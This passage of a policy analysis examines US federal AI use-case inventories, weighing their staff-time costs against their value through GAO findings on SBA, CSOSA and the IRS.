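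Smaller agencies have similar trouble. FedScoop reports that the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C., cited funding and staffing as "pressures" in its AI compliance plan, though the agency added that these pressures extended beyond its AI work.

Agencies can limit some of the harm from staff turnover with little effort by writing down their procedures, as GAO recommended to SBA after the staff who had handled its 2024 inventory left. Written instructions can't replace a team, but SBA's next official would have learned from them that a list of 21 uses existed.

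### Is the reporting worth the staff time?

Critics fairly complain that reporting mandates take time from other work. In July 2025, GAO counted 94 AI requirements that applied across the government or had government-wide implications, and the inventory is only one of them. Bracken reports that SBA's managers told their inspector general they had spent the past year improving computing infrastructure and network reliability, which would let the agency adopt more advanced tools later. That is a defensible priority for an agency with old computers and few specialists. Gersen and O'Connell's point about deadlines applies here too, because finishing an inventory entry due this month leaves less time for testing a system.

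Reports can also take more work than they appear to. SBA compiles several reports to Congress about small-business contracting from data that other agencies submit. Its officials told GAO that the data often have gaps or errors, and staff spend significant time getting them corrected before they can start writing. Experts whom GAO consulted suggested using AI to flag duplicates and missing fields. OMB could use the same approach on the AI inventories, though it would not need AI to find blanks.

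There is less evidence that inventories slow down useful AI. Reported uses rose by 40% between the 2024 and 2025 rounds, even excluding NASA and the Energy Department, whose totals jumped after a rule change. Agencies might have adopted AI even faster without the paperwork, but officials GAO interviewed about AI in small-business programs blamed cost, staffing, and security approvals for slow adoption, and GAO's list of barriers does not include inventories. The impact assessments and testing required for high-impact uses could cause more delay, though some delay is intended when software affects someone's benefits or liberty.

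Defenders of the mandate sometimes argue that an inventory is useful even if no outsider reads it, because compiling it teaches an agency what it has. For example, SBA overlooked a fraud model when it asked only its technology office, but found 21 uses of AI when it asked the whole agency in 2024. SBA published none of them, but when managers paused all of its AI a few months later, they would have needed a list like this to know what to pause. GAO does not say whether they used the 2024 list.

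The IRS case supports a weaker version of the argument. The agency's internal list was detailed enough for auditors to spot duplicate tools, but it had not stopped one team from building a tool much like another team's. Someone inside the agency also has to read the list, and the IRS had cut most of the team responsible for doing that.
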